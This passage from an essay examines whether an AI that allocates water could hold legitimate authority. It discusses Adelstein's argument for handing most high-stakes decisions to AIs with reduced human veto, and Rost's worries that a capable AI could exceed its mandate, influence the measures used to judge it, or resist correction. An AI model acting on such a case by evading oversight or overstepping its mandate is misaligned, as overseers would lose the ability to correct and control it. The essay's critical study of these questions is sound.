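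A model that chooses at random isn't necessarily undecided. If drinking doesn't weaken a patient's claim and the patients are otherwise alike, their claims are equal, and Broome's account of fairness supports a lottery. So disagreeing with most people doesn't prove the models wrong. Perhaps official rules should restrain people's readiness to penalise patients for their habits. The directing body has to decide whether blame counts, and it can't do that by testing whether models agree with the public.

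### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge fairness as recipients rather than allocators. Each model played one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure, and judged its own share. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket that he values at $73 in total. His share is proportional because it is worth more than a quarter of the total to him. He may still envy another pirate whose items he values at $90. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

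The researchers paired each of 150 people who had answered the same questions with one run of each model. The models gave the same answer as the person 55 to 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, did so 61 percent of the time. This is a weak result, since a coin toss would match half the answers to a yes-or-no question, but disagreement among people limits how high any model could score. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 70 percent of them. The models matched the most common human answer to each question 60 to 82 percent of the time.

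Models were generally stricter than people. They nearly always accepted envy-free shares but often rejected shares that were slightly short of envy-free, even though ten indivisible items often can't be divided without envy. When a swap would benefit both pirates, models made it more than 80 percent of the time and people less than half the time. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

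None of this shows how the same models would divide the treasure for others. Han and colleagues leave judgements by impartial observers to future work. The results are more relevant to an AI agent that bargains over water on a household's behalf, since a strict agent might reject a deal the family would gladly have accepted.

One finding probably does matter for allocators. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it in their written reasoning with an equal portion or with other pirates' shares, but when asked whether to swap, they reasoned mostly about the pirate's own gain. How someone poses a decision can therefore determine which standard of fairness is applied, even if nobody meant to choose one.

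### From test results to a deployed system

Most of these models are out of date, and newer ones may behave differently, but greater capability hasn't reliably made models better or more human-like allocators. Two of the models rated highest for general conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked 13th and 19th of 20 at allocating work. In the pirate study, the advanced reasoning models matched people less often than the small Phi-4 did. In the country comparisons by Trhlik and colleagues, context changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices most often and the smallest Llama model's least. A directing body therefore can't assume that a problem found in the current model will be gone in the next.

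The test cases are also much simpler than real decisions. A hospital has to consider tissue matches and waiting times, and a housing office can ask for more information, split a budget or pass a difficult case to a caseworker. A model that chooses badly between two options might do well if it had these other options. It might also use them badly, for example by sending every case from one neighbourhood for further checks.

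Bad results are still informative, because if a model favours one nationality when nothing else differs, a system built on it could do the same. Its developers need to show that they have prevented this. A test that finds no bias proves less. Suppose an authority tests a model on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and finds no bias. The true rate of bias could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, because at that rate a test of this size has a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. Among a million households, that would mean about 3,000 wrong decisions.

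Even this limit holds only if the test resembles the real work. The most useful test would therefore give the model the same instructions, kinds of files and options that it will have in use, and repeat each case several times. It would also compare the model with simple rules, since two of them beat every model at sharing out work and a decision tree slightly outdid the best trained model at predicting people's kidney decisions. The authority would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model or someone rewrote its instructions.

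## Whether better decisions would give an AI the right to make them

If an AI predicted people's needs better than any official, treated groups as equals and gave the same answer however someone worded the question, a regional water authority would have good reason to listen to it. That would not settle whether the AI may decide how much water each household gets, or whether households would have to comply with its decisions.

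### Expertise, legitimacy and acceptance

An AI shows expertise if it correctly calculates that a region's reservoirs will last until the rains as long as everyone uses no more than 120 litres a day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls someone whose judgement gives others a reason to believe something a theoretical authority, like a doctor making a diagnosis. A practical authority gives people a reason to act. If the AI has practical authority, a family has a duty to keep to 120 litres because the AI set that limit, even if the family thinks 140 would be safe.

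*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) distinguishes between authority and legitimacy, both of which a government needs. Authority is the moral power to create duties by giving commands. Legitimacy, for Estlund, is moral permission to give and enforce those commands because of the process that produced them. An AI might have permission to install valves that close at 120 litres even if nobody had a duty to save water because it told them to. In the broader sense, legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, which includes both this permission and authority.

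Sociologists often use "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean that the people subject to a power believe it is rightful. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word this way and argues that good performance doesn't guarantee legitimacy. Social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri thinks a perfectly benevolent AI could face the same kind of legitimacy crisis.

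The aid study in Bangladesh may show a similar gap between performance and acceptance. People thought the community meetings were fairer than the phone-based method, even though the meetings identified fewer of the poorest people. This may be partly because nobody had properly explained the phone method to them. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people were more willing to accept unfavorable decisions when authorities gave reasons they could understand.

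Acceptance matters in practice, because a family that thinks its ration is arbitrary may tamper with the meter. But it doesn't settle whether the AI has the right to decide. People might accept an AI because it has misled them, or reject a fair one because they distrust computers. Even if 90 percent of the region accepts the AI, the other 10 percent still depend on it for water.

People also don't consent to the AI's authority just by staying connected to the supply, since a household with only one water main has little choice. The philosopher David Hume rejected a similar argument about governments. He imagined a man who has been carried onto a ship without his consent and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The man doesn't agree to obey the captain by staying on board.

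### Better results as a ground for power

If consent can't justify the AI's power, better results might. Suppose 300 people would die in a drought if officials rationed the water, but only 50 if the AI did. Keeping the officials in charge would then mean 250 more deaths, and anyone who favors keeping them has to explain what justifies those deaths. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the strongest case for AI governance but ultimately doubts that people could check the results well enough.

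The philosopher A. John Simmons gives a counterexample to the idea that good results are enough to give someone the right to govern. If one state annexes part of another and then governs the people there well, the annexation still seems wrong. Defenders of the idea can reply that people react badly to the example because real annexations bring violence and injustice. But an AI could take over a neighbouring region's waterworks without hurting anyone, by changing some software, and then run them better. If that seems wrong too, violence can't be the whole explanation.

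Joseph Raz's theory explains how good results can create a duty to obey. One person normally has authority over another, he argues, if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by deciding for herself. A resident in a drought already has reason to use no more than her fair share of water. She can't work out that share, because it depends on the reservoirs, the weather and ten million other people. If the AI can, she does better by following its ration. Raz adds that the ration should replace her own estimate instead of being weighed against it.

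Raz's account limits the AI's authority to the people it helps and the matters where it helps them, so a farmer who understands her own well better than the AI does has no duty to follow its instructions about the well. Raz also thinks that people should make some choices for themselves even if they choose worse. Government psychologists might pick better friends for someone than he would, but he should still pick his own. An AI that sets someone's water ration therefore has no authority to decide whether he uses it for his garden or his bath.

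People must also be able to tell that the AI helps them. Raz's theory requires that people can form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises the theory for this in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert doesn't help people if working out what her directives require is as hard for them as judging the matter themselves. He adds that citizens may have reason to trust different experts, in which case no single expert has authority over them all. An AI could likewise lack authority over the whole region if half its people had good reason to trust one company's model and half another's.

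Stephen Darwall objects that a financial adviser may know what is best for a client's savings without any right to demand that the client obey. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow directives even if whoever issued them has no right to demand obedience. Applied to an allocator, this reply could mean that the resident ought to keep to 120 litres, but it doesn't show that the AI may close her valve when she goes over.

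### Adelstein's case for morally reflective AIs

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He expects them to be more virtuous than people, because developers can build them to be good, whereas evolution did not select people for morality. He also expects them to be far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with a world that other AIs are changing.

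Adelstein has in mind AIs that would change their values in response to moral arguments. Nearly every past society did something terrible that it thought was acceptable, and he thinks it would be suspicious if the present one were an exception. An AI that copied people's current values would preserve their mistakes. He doesn't think AI advice would be enough to correct those mistakes, because people tend to ignore moral conclusions they dislike. For example, he expects most people to go on neglecting the suffering of wild animals even if a superintelligent AI told them it was important.

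He sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What Adelstein looks for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence of no hidden aims, from good behaviour when the AI could misbehave or from studying its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth, perhaps with philosophers judging the AI better than the best humans |
| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising its values |
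| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions in question, and an immense lead over people before it makes most of them |
| Testing | Success at lower stakes, such as running a company, and then a period of deciding jointly with people |

Adelstein says that current AIs fail the coherence condition, and the experiments in which models' priorities changed between a news article and a video script support him. Philosophical aptitude may be the hardest condition to check. Forethought, the research organisation that published his essay, points out in its summary of an interview with him that people may be unable to recognise philosophy that is better than their own. If an AI concludes that the highlands should get half as much water as the city, the people who most need to know whether its reasoning is a moral discovery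 or a mistake may be unable to tell.

He has several replies to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people. Digital minds may one day vastly outnumber humans, so humans would disenfranchise far more beings by keeping all the power. If those minds could vote, most decisions would pass to them by ordinary democratic means. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. And he thinks taking part in decisions may be valuable only because it leads to better ones.

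The replies about digital minds and distant galaxies don't support giving control to an AI that supplies water to ten million humans. The remaining argument is that only the quality of decisions matters. Adelstein supports it by pointing out that few people object to denying children the vote. But children eventually get the vote, whereas adults under a superior AI would never catch up with it. He also compares a handover to electing representatives. Voters can remove a representative, and Adelstein accepts that an early handover should ideally be reversible too, through a legal process like a constitutional convention.

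### "What makes you boss?"

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two objections to rule by experts. One is that it would have bad results, such as greater inequality, and the other is that it would be wrong whatever its results. If an AI allocates resources better than people do, the first objection doesn't apply, so the case against it has to rest on other grounds.

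Estlund's objection is of this sort. According to an article on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the argument he rejects is that some political questions have correct answers, that some people know more of these answers than others, and that their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else. Estlund accepts the first two claims but denies that authority follows from them, and calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy.

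Estlund gives the example of religion. Even if one religion is true and its followers know best how everyone should live, people who reasonably but mistakenly doubt it don't have to obey them. He concludes that a justification for power has to be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. The views of crazy or vicious people don't qualify, but many mistaken views do.

In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about the tool's limitations. Rost reads the ruling as letting judges use the software to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Even if COMPAS predicted reoffending better than judges do, that wouldn't give it the right to decide who goes to prison.

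In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund's case for democracy rests on more than numbers. Tossing a coin between two policies would give everyone equal influence, since no one would have any, but nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because a trial is fairly good at finding the truth and people with very different views can accept the procedure.

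According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, since it is less unjust for the well informed to rule. If he is correct, ordinary voters have less right to allocate water than they think, but that doesn't by itself give the AI the right to allocate it.

A better reply for a defender of AI authority is that an AI could earn the general acceptance that human experts lack. If the reservoirs it managed never ran dry in ten years while those of neighbouring regions did, doubting its skill would eventually become unreasonable. This reply works for hydrology, but not for the question of how much more a litre of water should count when it goes to someone worse off, because reasonable people can still disagree about that after the AI has correctly predicted every effect of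 every plan. So the reply supports letting the AI decide how to achieve an aim, but not what the aim should be.

### Reasons that people can assess

Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens could accept its basic principles. They can't judge whether to accept reasons they don't understand. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. An AI's reasoning is opaque if people can't examine it, either because they lack the tools or because a company keeps it secret, as the developer of COMPAS did. Better tools and laws could fix this. Reasoning is incomprehensible if no human could follow it even with full access, and better tools and laws wouldn't change that.

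In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that relying on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. He reasons that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that relying more on algorithms leaves less room for either.

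Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each new item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. This wastes less room than sorting them by type, but the workers can't find anything unless the software directs them. They know what the system is for but not how it works. Danaher thinks that isn't enough when a government has power over people, because they must be able to question the factors behind its decisions. He doubts that disclosure laws would fully solve the problem, since many systems learn their own rules and depend on layers of other programs that no one person understands.

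He admits that rejecting algorithms would also have moral drawbacks. Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom overworked officials miss and, if carefully designed, might be less biased than those officials.

A defender of the AI can also challenge the premise that algorithms leave less room for understanding. A decision can be hard to find but easy to check. No known method quickly finds the fairest schedule of power cuts in every large case, yet anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm that a schedule gives every household at least twelve hours of electricity. Proving that no schedule could give them thirteen is much harder, but the utility could still publish the schedule, state its aim and invite anyone to propose a better one. People would have a reason they could assess, even if nobody could follow the search that produced the schedule.

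*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) challenges the other premise. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to be subject to those duties in the way human rulers are. This may be true of the software, but a parliament that installs it still has its own duties. If the highlands lose their water, the parliament owes people there an explanation beyond saying that the system decided.

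Human governments may not meet Rawls's standard either. Some citizens think justice means rewarding people according to what they deserve, and others reject the idea. Whichever principle a society builds its institutions on, some people have to live under one they don't accept. An AI's defenders can fairly say it shouldn't need an agreement that no government has ever achieved. But this answers only the demand that people accept the reasons for decisions. Making those reasons understandable is much easier, and governments often do it.

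### Visible equality and domination

Thomas Christiano argues that a society should treat its members as equals in a way they can see. People disagree about justice, and everyone is prone to error and bias, so each person has reason to be suspicious of anyone else who claims to know what fairness requires. Giving everyone a vote is a form of equality they can all recognise. Someone who then ignores the result puts their own judgement above everybody else's.

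An allocator could treat people as equals even if they cannot see that it does. Suppose it gives the highlands 100 litres per person and the city 120, because it correctly predicts that highland springs will make up the difference. The highlanders cannot tell this from neglect. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall question whether visible equality should matter so much, and it is hard to believe that it always comes first if securing it would mean 250 more deaths.

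Christiano could still accept an AI with authority to carry out an elected assembly's decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his kind of theory, the assembly has authority in its own right, while ministries and courts have theirs mainly as instruments for carrying out and limiting its decisions. An AI could be such an instrument. If the assembly decided that nobody should get less than 100 litres, the AI's schedule could carry the same authority as a ministry's. This seems the most promising basis for an AI's authority, but it rules out what Adelstein most wants, an AI that corrects the aims people vote for.

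Philip Pettit is concerned with power that people can't control, even if nobody misuses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his definition, in which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in some of the other's choices, at will and with impunity. By this definition, even a kind master dominates a slave. On this view, "antipower" makes people free by giving them some control in return over whoever has power over them.

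An AI's defenders could answer that if its design made arbitrary cut-offs impossible, it wouldn't have the power to interfere at will and so wouldn't dominate anyone. They could compare it to a river, which can leave a village dry but doesn't dominate it. Rost leaves room for this kind of answer but notes that nobody has shown how to build such constraints into an AI much more capable than its overseers. And if the developer could later change the constraints, the people who depend on the AI would be subject to the developer's power.

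Defenders of the AI could add that taking the valves away from it would only give them to a minister, who might be worse. That is a good reply to anyone who objects to AI as such, but it doesn't answer Pettit, who would want people to control the minister too.

### The same allocator with a veto

A benevolent, accurate AI that allocates the region's water could be set up in two ways. In the first, nobody can overrule it. In the second, an elected assembly can block any plan before it takes effect, and engineers can then run the network on the assembly's plan instead. The theories have different implications for the two arrangements.

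| Ground for judging | Nobody can overrule it | The assembly can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Results alone | Legitimate while it decides best | Legitimate, but bad vetoes are a loss |
| Raz | Binds people who can tell that it helps them | The same |
| Estlund | No right to rule while reasonable people can doubt it | Can share in the assembly's right |
| Rawls and Danaher | Fails if people can't assess its reasons | Fails for the same reason |
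| Christiano | Fails, because its equal treatment isn't visible | Passes if the assembly also sets the aim |
| Pettit | Dominates everyone | Doesn't, if people control the assembly |

People living under an AI that nobody can overrule might have nothing to complain about for decades, but they depend on it staying benevolent and can do nothing if it doesn't. Giving an assembly a veto solves this problem but doesn't help people understand the AI, and an assembly that can't understand a plan can only guess whether to block it.

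Adelstein argues that a president who could overrule a wiser AI would make its decisions worse, just as a beginner who could veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would make him play worse. The argument holds if, for example, the AI makes 1,000 plans, 10 of which are mistakes, and an assembly with a veto blocks 5 of the mistakes but also replaces 20 good plans with bad ones. There would then be 25 bad plans instead of 10.

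But mistakes in allocating water can vary in harm far more than bad chess moves do. Suppose one of the 5 mistakes that the assembly blocks would have been a disaster, as harmful as 100 ordinary mistakes. Without the veto, the total harm equals 109 ordinary mistakes. With it, the total is still 25. The veto is therefore worth having if the assembly can recognise disasters, even if it judges ordinary plans poorly, and the assembly would do better still to use it rarely. Chess players also agree about what counts as winning, whereas an assembly may disagree with the AI's aim. If it blocks a plan for that reason, it may not be making a mistake.

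If only the minister can use the veto, it protects people from domination by the AI but not by the minister. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency". They argue that a human must answer for some decisions, however capable the algorithm is.

### When checks fail together

A veto works only if the people who hold it can judge when to use it. Rost thinks most theories of government take this ability for granted, because rulers and the people they govern have always had roughly similar minds. He sets six conditions that an AI with governing power would have to meet and applies them to a hypothetical superintelligence. This system has a limited task, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. People can override it and must renew its mandate regularly. It also tries to do its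 job, so any failures aren't due to malice.

| Condition | Question | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess its reasons? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control it? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |
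| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Will it accept correction and shutdown? | Depends on technical progress |

Subsidiarity fails because a very capable AI's task tends to grow. Legislatures that see it succeed may give it more to do, it may step outside its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and many tasks have no clear boundary. An AI that rations water, for instance, soon affects which crops farmers can grow and therefore the price of food. Each extension could be democratic. Legal limits may do little to prevent this, judging by the European Union, where national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to them. They first gathered enough objections to force a review in 2012. The European Commission withdrew the proposal but did not accept the objection, citing instead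 a lack of support among governments.

Rost's most original claim is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all fail together with a far more capable AI, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the AI does. In existing institutions, one check can fail while others hold. A central bank may explain itself badly, but it still has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its governor.

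If three checks each miss one serious mistake in ten, and they work independently, only one mistake in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same analysts, and those analysts can't follow the AI in one case in ten, then one mistake in ten gets past all three. A fourth check that relied on the same analysts wouldn't help.

Rost considers the objection that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to reject a superintelligent ruler. He replies that the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet its standard for accountability, while sentencing software partly fails its standard for legitimacy. This shows that the framework doesn't reject every unelected body. But the argument is circular in another way. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" when it weakens the checks that work on existing institutions, so a radical gap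 weakens them by definition. He does add a plausible explanation of why the checks would weaken together. People would still have to find out whether the gap is radical for a particular AI.

### The comparison with central banks

Central banks are the best example of a democracy giving power to experts whose reasoning most people can't follow. Governments let them set interest rates because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before elections. In return, central banks publish minutes, testify to legislatures and work towards targets such as an inflation rate. Rost cites Paul Tucker's view that such delegation is legitimate only if the mandate is clear and limited and the bank is open about what it does.

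Rost thinks these arrangements work because the gap is modest. Legislators have economists on their staff who can tell whether the bank is meeting its target. A superintelligence working on complex problems might produce results that only it could explain, and it could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it.

An AI with a narrower job, such as managing a water supply, is closer to a central bank than to Rost's superintelligence. Anyone can tell whether water comes out of the tap, and inspectors can measure a reservoir's level without understanding the software that manages it. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. He also says there is no equivalent to replacing a central bank's governor when the decision-maker isn't a person, which seems too strong. A utility could switch to another company's model or go back to last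 year's version, and this may be easier than dismissing a governor, provided the utility hasn't come to depend on the current model.

In another respect, the comparison makes the AI's case look stronger than it is. A central bank mostly sets one interest rate for the whole economy, so people can judge much of its performance by a single inflation figure. An allocator makes a separate decision about each household. The region's reservoirs could be full and its average supply excellent while 2,000 families went without water because of an error in their records. Those families have individual claims, and nobody could tell from region-wide targets that the AI had ignored them.

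### More than one AI

Rost assumes a single AI and admits that having several with different aims that could check one another would change his conclusions, especially about resilience and non-domination. Legislators can ask economists who don't work for the central bank to help them understand monetary policy. Other AIs could help in the same way. One might explain a water plan to the assembly in plain language, and another might check the plan for families that the allocator had missed.

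Adelstein proposes a similar arrangement to stop any one company from taking power. Governments would hand over a decision only if the leading models from several developers agreed on the plan, and human and AI investigators would check that the models weren't colluding. This would make it harder for one developer to secretly bias the plan in its own favor. It offers less protection against shared errors. Models trained on similar data might all overlook the same families, and their agreement would make the flawed plan look more reliable than it was. People could also have as little power under three AIs accountable only to one another as they would under one.

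The models might also produce conflicting recommendations. If one is built to maximise total benefit and another to protect the worst off, they could both correctly predict every effect of a plan and still reach a deadlock, while ten million people need water tonight. A fourth model could break the tie only by favouring one aim over the other, and somebody would have had to choose that model.

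## Who should set the system's aims

If nobody specifies whether an allocator should maximise total benefit or put the worst off first, its developer decides by default, because training still gives the system priorities. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling an AI "aligned", meaning that it acts on the right aims or values, makes sense only if we say for whom. A water allocator could pursue its objective perfectly, publish everything it does, and still serve the company that runs it at the expense of households, so the choice of who directs it matters as much as the quality of the software.

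### The candidates

| Directing body | Who authorises it | Who is left out | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its owners, and whoever signs the contract | Residents, who are neither | Executives or investors change the aims to suit themselves |
| Government | Voters, where elections are free | Non-citizens, and groups that always lose elections | A leader rewards supporters with water |
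| Independent agency | A legislature, by law | People whose problem falls outside its mandate | The company it oversees supplies its data and hires its staff |
| Elected assembly | Voters | Small, scattered minorities | Donors fund candidates, or a party redraws the districts |
| Assembly chosen by lot | The legislature that convenes it | Groups too small for the draw to pick up | Organisers choose the experts and write the briefings |
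| International body | Member states, by treaty | People whose governments don't speak for them | The states that pay for it set its agenda |

The developer knows the system best but has the weakest authorisation to set its aims. Some developers have asked the public for help, though a company that pays for a consultation is free to ignore it. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for people to take part in decisions about its AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that the projects shared several rarely stated assumptions, and they encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the tech industry.

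An elected government has a better claim to set the aims, but only if it uses the powers that voters gave it. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that using software to allocate welfare or housing is an exercise of public power and so needs authorisation in law. They complain that officials routinely introduce such systems without a legislative vote or public debate. They would also let bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils reject a system in their own area. Such a veto is harder to allow for water, because an upstream town that rejects rationing can leave the towns downstream dry. Letting a town decide how to divide its share would be safer than letting it decide how large that share should be.

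A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but it can easily miss a small group. In an assembly of 150 people drawn from a region of 10 million, a highland population of 1 million would get about 15 seats. A community of 10,000 would have an 86 percent chance of getting none.

Countries that share a river need an international body to make decisions about it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether individuals or states should be represented in such decisions. If a country of 9 million and a country of 1 million have one vote each, each person in the smaller country counts nine times as much as a person in the larger one. Widespread obedience to the body's rules also wouldn't prove that people had authorised them. Mei and Broyde point out that Meta changed how it handles data worldwide to comply with European law. They attribute this to the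 cost of disobeying rather than admiration for European values, since European regulators have fined Meta more than €2.5 billion.

How people are represented can determine which aim is chosen, even if everyone is honest and nobody's preferences change. In the earlier example, plan A was best for the city's 6 million people, plan B for the towns' 3 million and plan C for the highlands' 1 million. An assembly with seats in proportion to population would choose A, because the city has a majority. A council with one seat per region would choose B, because the towns and the highlands prefer it to A, and the city and the towns prefer it to C.

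No single candidate seems good enough to set the system's aims alone. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* reaches a similar conclusion about experts and democratic procedures, and proposes combining them with safeguards against monopoly. For a system that allocates water, an elected legislature might set the aim and a guaranteed minimum, an agency might turn them into numbers, and an assembly chosen by lot might question those numbers in public.

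### Agreement without a shared morality

Members of the directing body will disagree about morality. Gabriel argues that they shouldn't respond by looking for the true moral theory and building it into the AI. Even if somebody found it, they couldn't convince everyone who reasonably held other beliefs, so using it would impose one group's values on the rest.

Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people can endorse for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One resident may believe that human life is sacred, another that the state owes services in return for taxes, and a third that thirst is bad. All three can support 50 litres of water a day for everyone. Gabriel describes three ways to find such principles: building on what people already accept, such as human rights; asking what they would choose without knowing their own position in society; and letting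 them discuss and vote.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They think the aims developers often give for an AI, that it should follow human intentions or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the AI's behaviour to the people it affects. Suppose a water board asks an AI to cut the highlands' ration. The AI can be helpful to the board and honest about the cut, but it can't tell whether the cut is a wrongful harm without knowing what the highlanders are owed. An AI that obeyed the board perfectly could still be misaligned, because the right target, as Gabriel explained in a talk on the paper, is whatever principles come out of a fair process.

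Some people have more at stake than others, which raises the further question of what makes the process fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. An ordinary vote doesn't do this, because it gives the same weight to a household that would lose its lawn and one that would lose its home dialysis. But weighting the votes would require agreement on whose claims are stronger, which is often what people are voting about. It seems better to give everyone one vote and protect the strongest claims with a guaranteed minimum that a vote can't easily remove.

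The main objection is that people may agree on too little to guide anyone. Gabriel raises this himself, citing a survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI. The survey found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but large differences in what people meant by these words and how they would apply them. Companies had written more of the documents than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Human rights have a similar problem. Nearly everyone accepts a right not to be attacked, but that gives little guidance on how to divide a reservoir's water. Rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

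Supporters of plans A, B and C could all sincerely say they wanted a fair allocation. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, finds the same difficulty in the data that developers use to train AI. When people judge which of two answers better follows a set of principles, the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of cases.

Even limited agreement can rule out some allocations. If nearly everyone accepts a minimum of 50 litres, the allocator must not leave the highlands with 20, however people want the rest of the water divided. People may not agree on how to divide water above the minimum, so the body will need a procedure for deciding. A few people will reject even the minimum, perhaps because they think nobody should get water without paying for it. They can have a fair hearing and a chance to change the rule later, but it will still apply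 to them. Like Adelstein, Gabriel wants principles to remain open to revision, in case people now agree on something unjust.

### Choosing without knowing your place

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested whether Rawls's veil changes the principles people choose for an AI. In five online studies, 2,508 participants each harvested trees in a group of four, although the other three members were really computer programs. Some positions in the group had far more trees than others. Participants chose between an AI assistant that helped the most disadvantaged players and one that collected as many trees as possible by helping players who already had plenty. Only some participants knew their position when they chose.

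In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their position were more likely to choose to help the worst off. Their odds of doing so were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high as those of people who knew their position. In one of the two largest studies, the odds were 2.6 times as high. At that ratio, if half of the people who knew their position chose to help the worst off, about 72 percent of those who didn't know would do the same.

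The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. Among people who had chosen to help the worst off and would now be worse off for it, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen to collect the most trees. When that choice would now make them worse off, 29 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 33 percent of the others.

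This is some evidence that the veil can produce principles that people still accept after they learn where they stand. Participants who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice were much more likely to favour the worst off, whereas their politics and attitudes to risk explained little. But the veil's effect on choices wasn't statistically significant in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B". The phrase "most disadvantaged" may therefore have contributed to the effect in the other studies. The fifth study had only 235 participants, so it may also have missed a real effect.

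The choice was also narrow, because participants couldn't choose a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total, the kind of mixture people favoured in earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues. A real directing body can't put its members behind a veil of ignorance, because a highland representative knows where she lives. But it could make them choose rules before anyone knows where the next drought will strike, which would hide at least part of what they need to know to favour themselves.

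### Writing a statement that a group can support

Another approach is to let people keep their opinions and help them find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the members the leading statements. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

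More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and opinions within groups tended to move closer together. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's views.

A directing body could use a system like this to find out what residents might accept, at a scale that human mediators couldn't manage. But a lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the system didn't check facts. It also chose statements by how much support they would get, and a vague statement is often easier to support than a precise one. For example, a group that endorses "water should go first to those who need it most" hasn't said whether a farm needs it more than a laundry.

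### A sharing rule designed to win votes

DeepMind researchers have also used AI to design the allocation rule itself. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller number, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

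The researchers compared the AI's rule with three familiar ones. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the other three players each put in their 2 coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
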